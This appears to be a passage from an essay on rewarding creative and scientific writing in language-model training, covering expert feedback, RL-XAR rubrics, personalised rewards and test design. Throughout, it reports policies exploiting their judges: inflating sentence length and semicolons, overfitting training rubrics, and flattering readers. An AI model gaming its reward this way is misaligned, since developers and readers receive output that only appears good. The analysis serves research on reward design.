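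Experts can also explain their judgement in words. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a developer could save by teaching an expert's reasons to a cheap judge. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and another copy of Qwen3-8B judged them. When the expert's scores began to fall, or at regular intervals, the researchers collected new comments on the latest stories and updated the judge. These updates refit the judge on recent data as training produced new ways to exploit it.

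The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.1. Training directly on its scores raised them by 39 points out of 100, which Ye and Benton treated as the upper limit for any method. This required roughly 150,000 graded stories. The last column in the table estimates what such methods might cost with real experts. It uses approximate numbers of stories and assumes that each comment costs $20, the price of one expert assessment in *Art or Artifice?*.

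| How the judge learns from the expert | Stories the expert reads | Share of the 39-point gain | Cost at $20 a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rubric based on the comments | 3,000 | up to 35% | $60,000 |
| Fine-tuning on the comments, with few examples | 7,500 | about 80% | $150,000 |
| Fine-tuning on the comments, with many examples | 50,000 | 100% | $1 million |
| No cheap judge: the expert scores everything | 150,000 | 100% | $3 million |

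Writing 7,500 comments at half an hour a story would take one person about two working years, but the comments were useful. When Ye and Benton trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. An editor could therefore write notes as usual, without scoring each story out of 100.

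Much of the expert's time in the rubric version went to checking whether the policy had begun to exploit the judge. Skipping those checks would be risky because the damage proved hard to reverse. Even the most expensive option, training on Claude's own scores, had limits. The expert read one story at a time, and as training continued, the stories became too similar and Ye and Benton had to choose by hand where to stop.

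No human read the stories for the experiment. Claude's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, and a panel of human experts would probably disagree more, which would make their reasons harder to teach. Because Claude both wrote the comments and judged the final stories, the results show how cheaply a small model can learn Claude's taste. Heilig's experiments with OpenAI's models show that a language model's taste can be badly wrong.

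### Learning from published prose

Comments are expensive, but libraries are full of expert writing. The fourth part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper led by Meta's AI researchers, describes a method for turning that writing into a reward, called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

The method was developed because ordinary AI judges tended to prefer AI writing to human writing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote missing sections of published scientific papers, at about the length of the originals, and judged their own and each other's versions against the human ones. When simply asked which was better, the judges chose the model's version in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With a rubric from GPT-5.6, the model's version scored higher every time. Rubrics of this kind tended to list everything in the paper, so a section that summarised all of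 it scored well, while a human author's section lost points for leaving things out.

RL-XAR is based on the assumption that the published text is better than a model's, and it searches for rubrics that score the published text higher. One language model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and another revises those instructions using cases where a model's text outscored the human text. On held-out papers, the human sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's under the initial rubrics and 2.76 points higher under the revised ones, which rewarded concision and good judgement about what belonged in the section. The developer then trains the policy on the revised rubrics and can repeat the search to find remaining faults.

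The fiction experiment used public-domain books, some by Pulitzer and Nobel winners. Qwen3.5-27B read a story up to the middle of a scene and then continued it. On a scale where the original author's continuation scores 10, training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best competitor without this training, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. GPT-5.6 gave these scores. It had not been the judge during training, but it used the same rubrics that Qwen had trained on.

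In blind comparisons, human readers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's 19 times out of 20, and its paper sections 16 times out of 18. The samples were small, but luck would almost never produce such lopsided counts. The main weakness is that the readers were the paper's own authors, who knew what faults the method was supposed to remove, such as limp similes, and could have recognised its style. They did not compare the trained model's stories with Claude's or with the original books.

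The method needs no new annotations, but it needs a powerful judge. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, even the learned rubrics ranked a model's stories above the human ones. The judge used in training had 2.4 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many as the policy. Encyclopedia articles were even harder, and training raised the policy's score on them only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6.

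### Is resemblance to published work a proxy too?

The policy had already begun to exploit the reward. The researchers measured some surface features of the story continuations, and also tried adding to the reward a simple program that compares these features with those of the original author's text.

| Feature | Original authors | Untrained model | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
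| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs per continuation | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model's sentences were too short, and training made them nearly 60% longer than those of the authors it was supposed to match. It also went from using too few semicolons to too many. The policy seems to have learned to exaggerate the features of literary prose. The rubric didn't penalize this, since the score was the same with and without the correction. Exaggerated plot or sentiment would be harder to catch than extra semicolons, which a program can count.

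The experiment on scientific papers shows a similar problem with the rubrics themselves. After one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors' 10. Its score on a second set, written to find its remaining faults, had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4, so repeating the process helps, but it requires another search and another training run.

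Some evidence suggests that the rubrics respond to quality and not just to signs of human authorship. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when they came from papers rated high-quality, 0.95 when the papers were rated middling and 0.37 when they were rated weak. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have favoured all three groups about equally.

Still, published books differ from a model's stories in many ways that have nothing to do with merit. Most public-domain fiction is nearly a century old or older, so a rubric that separates it from a new story might reward old-fashioned diction. The instructions tell the revising model to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", which works only if that model can distinguish the two. The method also treats every departure from the published text as a potential fault. If a policy wrote something better than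 the original, or good in a way that no prize-winner had tried, the revising model would look for reasons to mark it down, whereas Hume's critics could change their minds about a new kind of book.

RL-XAR is therefore better suited to closing a known gap than to going beyond it. Closing the gap would still be useful. Further training ChatGPT on authors' complete works showed that a model can please experts by learning from published prose, even without a rubric.

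### One reader's taste

Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, argued in 2026 that a product meant to please everyone cannot have taste. The magazine whose readers split 60 to 40 between plain and ornate prose is a simple example. A policy trained on their pooled votes would write almost nothing but plain prose because more readers voted for it, without anyone having chosen that style for a reason.

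A personalised reward depends on the reader as well as the text. The main obstacle is the number of judgements it needs. If someone spends two minutes on each pair of short passages for eight hours a day, they get through 240 pairs, and would need about 183 working days to produce as many as LitBench's training set. A practical system therefore learns most of the reward from everyone and only a few numbers from each person, for example

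r(text, reader) = quality(text) + w(reader) · ornateness(text)

Only w differs between readers, and a few choices are enough to estimate its sign. If a reader follows their usual taste in 80% of choices between equally good stories, then most of their first five choices will match that taste 94% of the time. The same approach works for a group, such as a magazine's subscribers, with more votes but less precision about each member.

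This would let the model please all 100 readers, but it only partly answers Romero. The system would give one reader plain prose and another ornate prose without preferring either. A developer who wants the model's writing to have its own character could instead train it on one editor's choices and accept that some people will dislike the result. That would also be closer to Rao's idea of taste as choices that someone doesn't want you to make. But the reward would be only as good as the editor, who would have to supply or approve thousands of judgements.

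Personal rewards are also easier to exploit in one respect, because a policy that knows its reader can learn what flatters them. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user profile was enough to increase inappropriate agreement. A personal reward can also hold people to their old tastes. The woman who disliked difficult poems for a week before she loved them would have stopped receiving them after a few days of votes. A developer could reserve some stories for things the reader has not asked for, and accept that some will get low votes.

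### How to test a method

A convincing test of any of these methods would use judges unconnected to the training reward. It would have experts read the work blind, have someone read many outputs together, and repeat the readings after some months. Three of the studies above trained a policy on fiction and described their tests in detail:

| Study | Unconnected judges | Blind human reading | Many outputs together | Repeat after months |
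|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Yes, models from three other companies | Professional annotators, with the order randomised | Only a measure of randomness | None reported |
| *Aligning Autoresearch* | Partly: a new judge, but the training rubrics | The paper's authors | Only averages of surface features | None reported |
| Ye and Benton | No, the same model taught the judge and scored the results | None | A check for collapse, to decide when to stop | None reported |

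An unconnected judge should use different criteria from the training judge, as well as come from a different developer. GPT-5.6 came from a different company than RL-XAR's training judge, but it applied the same rubrics, so it could miss the same faults. Mahmoud and colleagues found what the rubric left out only because they also asked for an overall preference. For fiction, a developer could ask an editor to judge the stories without a list of criteria.

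The expert readers shouldn't work for the developer or know which method is being tested. They should also compare the new method with its strongest rival. Beating the untrained model, as Rubric Curriculum RL and RL-XAR did in human tests, is a low bar, because fixed rubrics and ordinary reward models beat that model too, at least according to LLM judges.

Reading many outputs together requires no special expertise. Suppose a policy puts a dying grandmother in 40% of its stories. Someone who reads one story can't know that this is a habit, but someone who reads ten will find her in at least two about 95% of the time. Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize uses a language model to do this kind of reading during training. A final test should use new prompts and a human reader, who should also look for habits that nobody thought to list.

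Repeating the test matters because every result in this table is a first reaction, and hindsight feedback on a story has to come from real readers. After six months, the developer would show the original texts to the same readers and to some new ones. Including new readers would help distinguish a change in the returning readers from a change in fashion.

None of this is expensive by the standards of training. Two hundred pairs (400 stories) are enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split fairly reliably. If three experts each read all 400 stories at $20 a story, the first round costs $24,000. A second round brings the total to $48,000, plus something for the new readers. That is about the price of the cheapest option in the table of expert comments.
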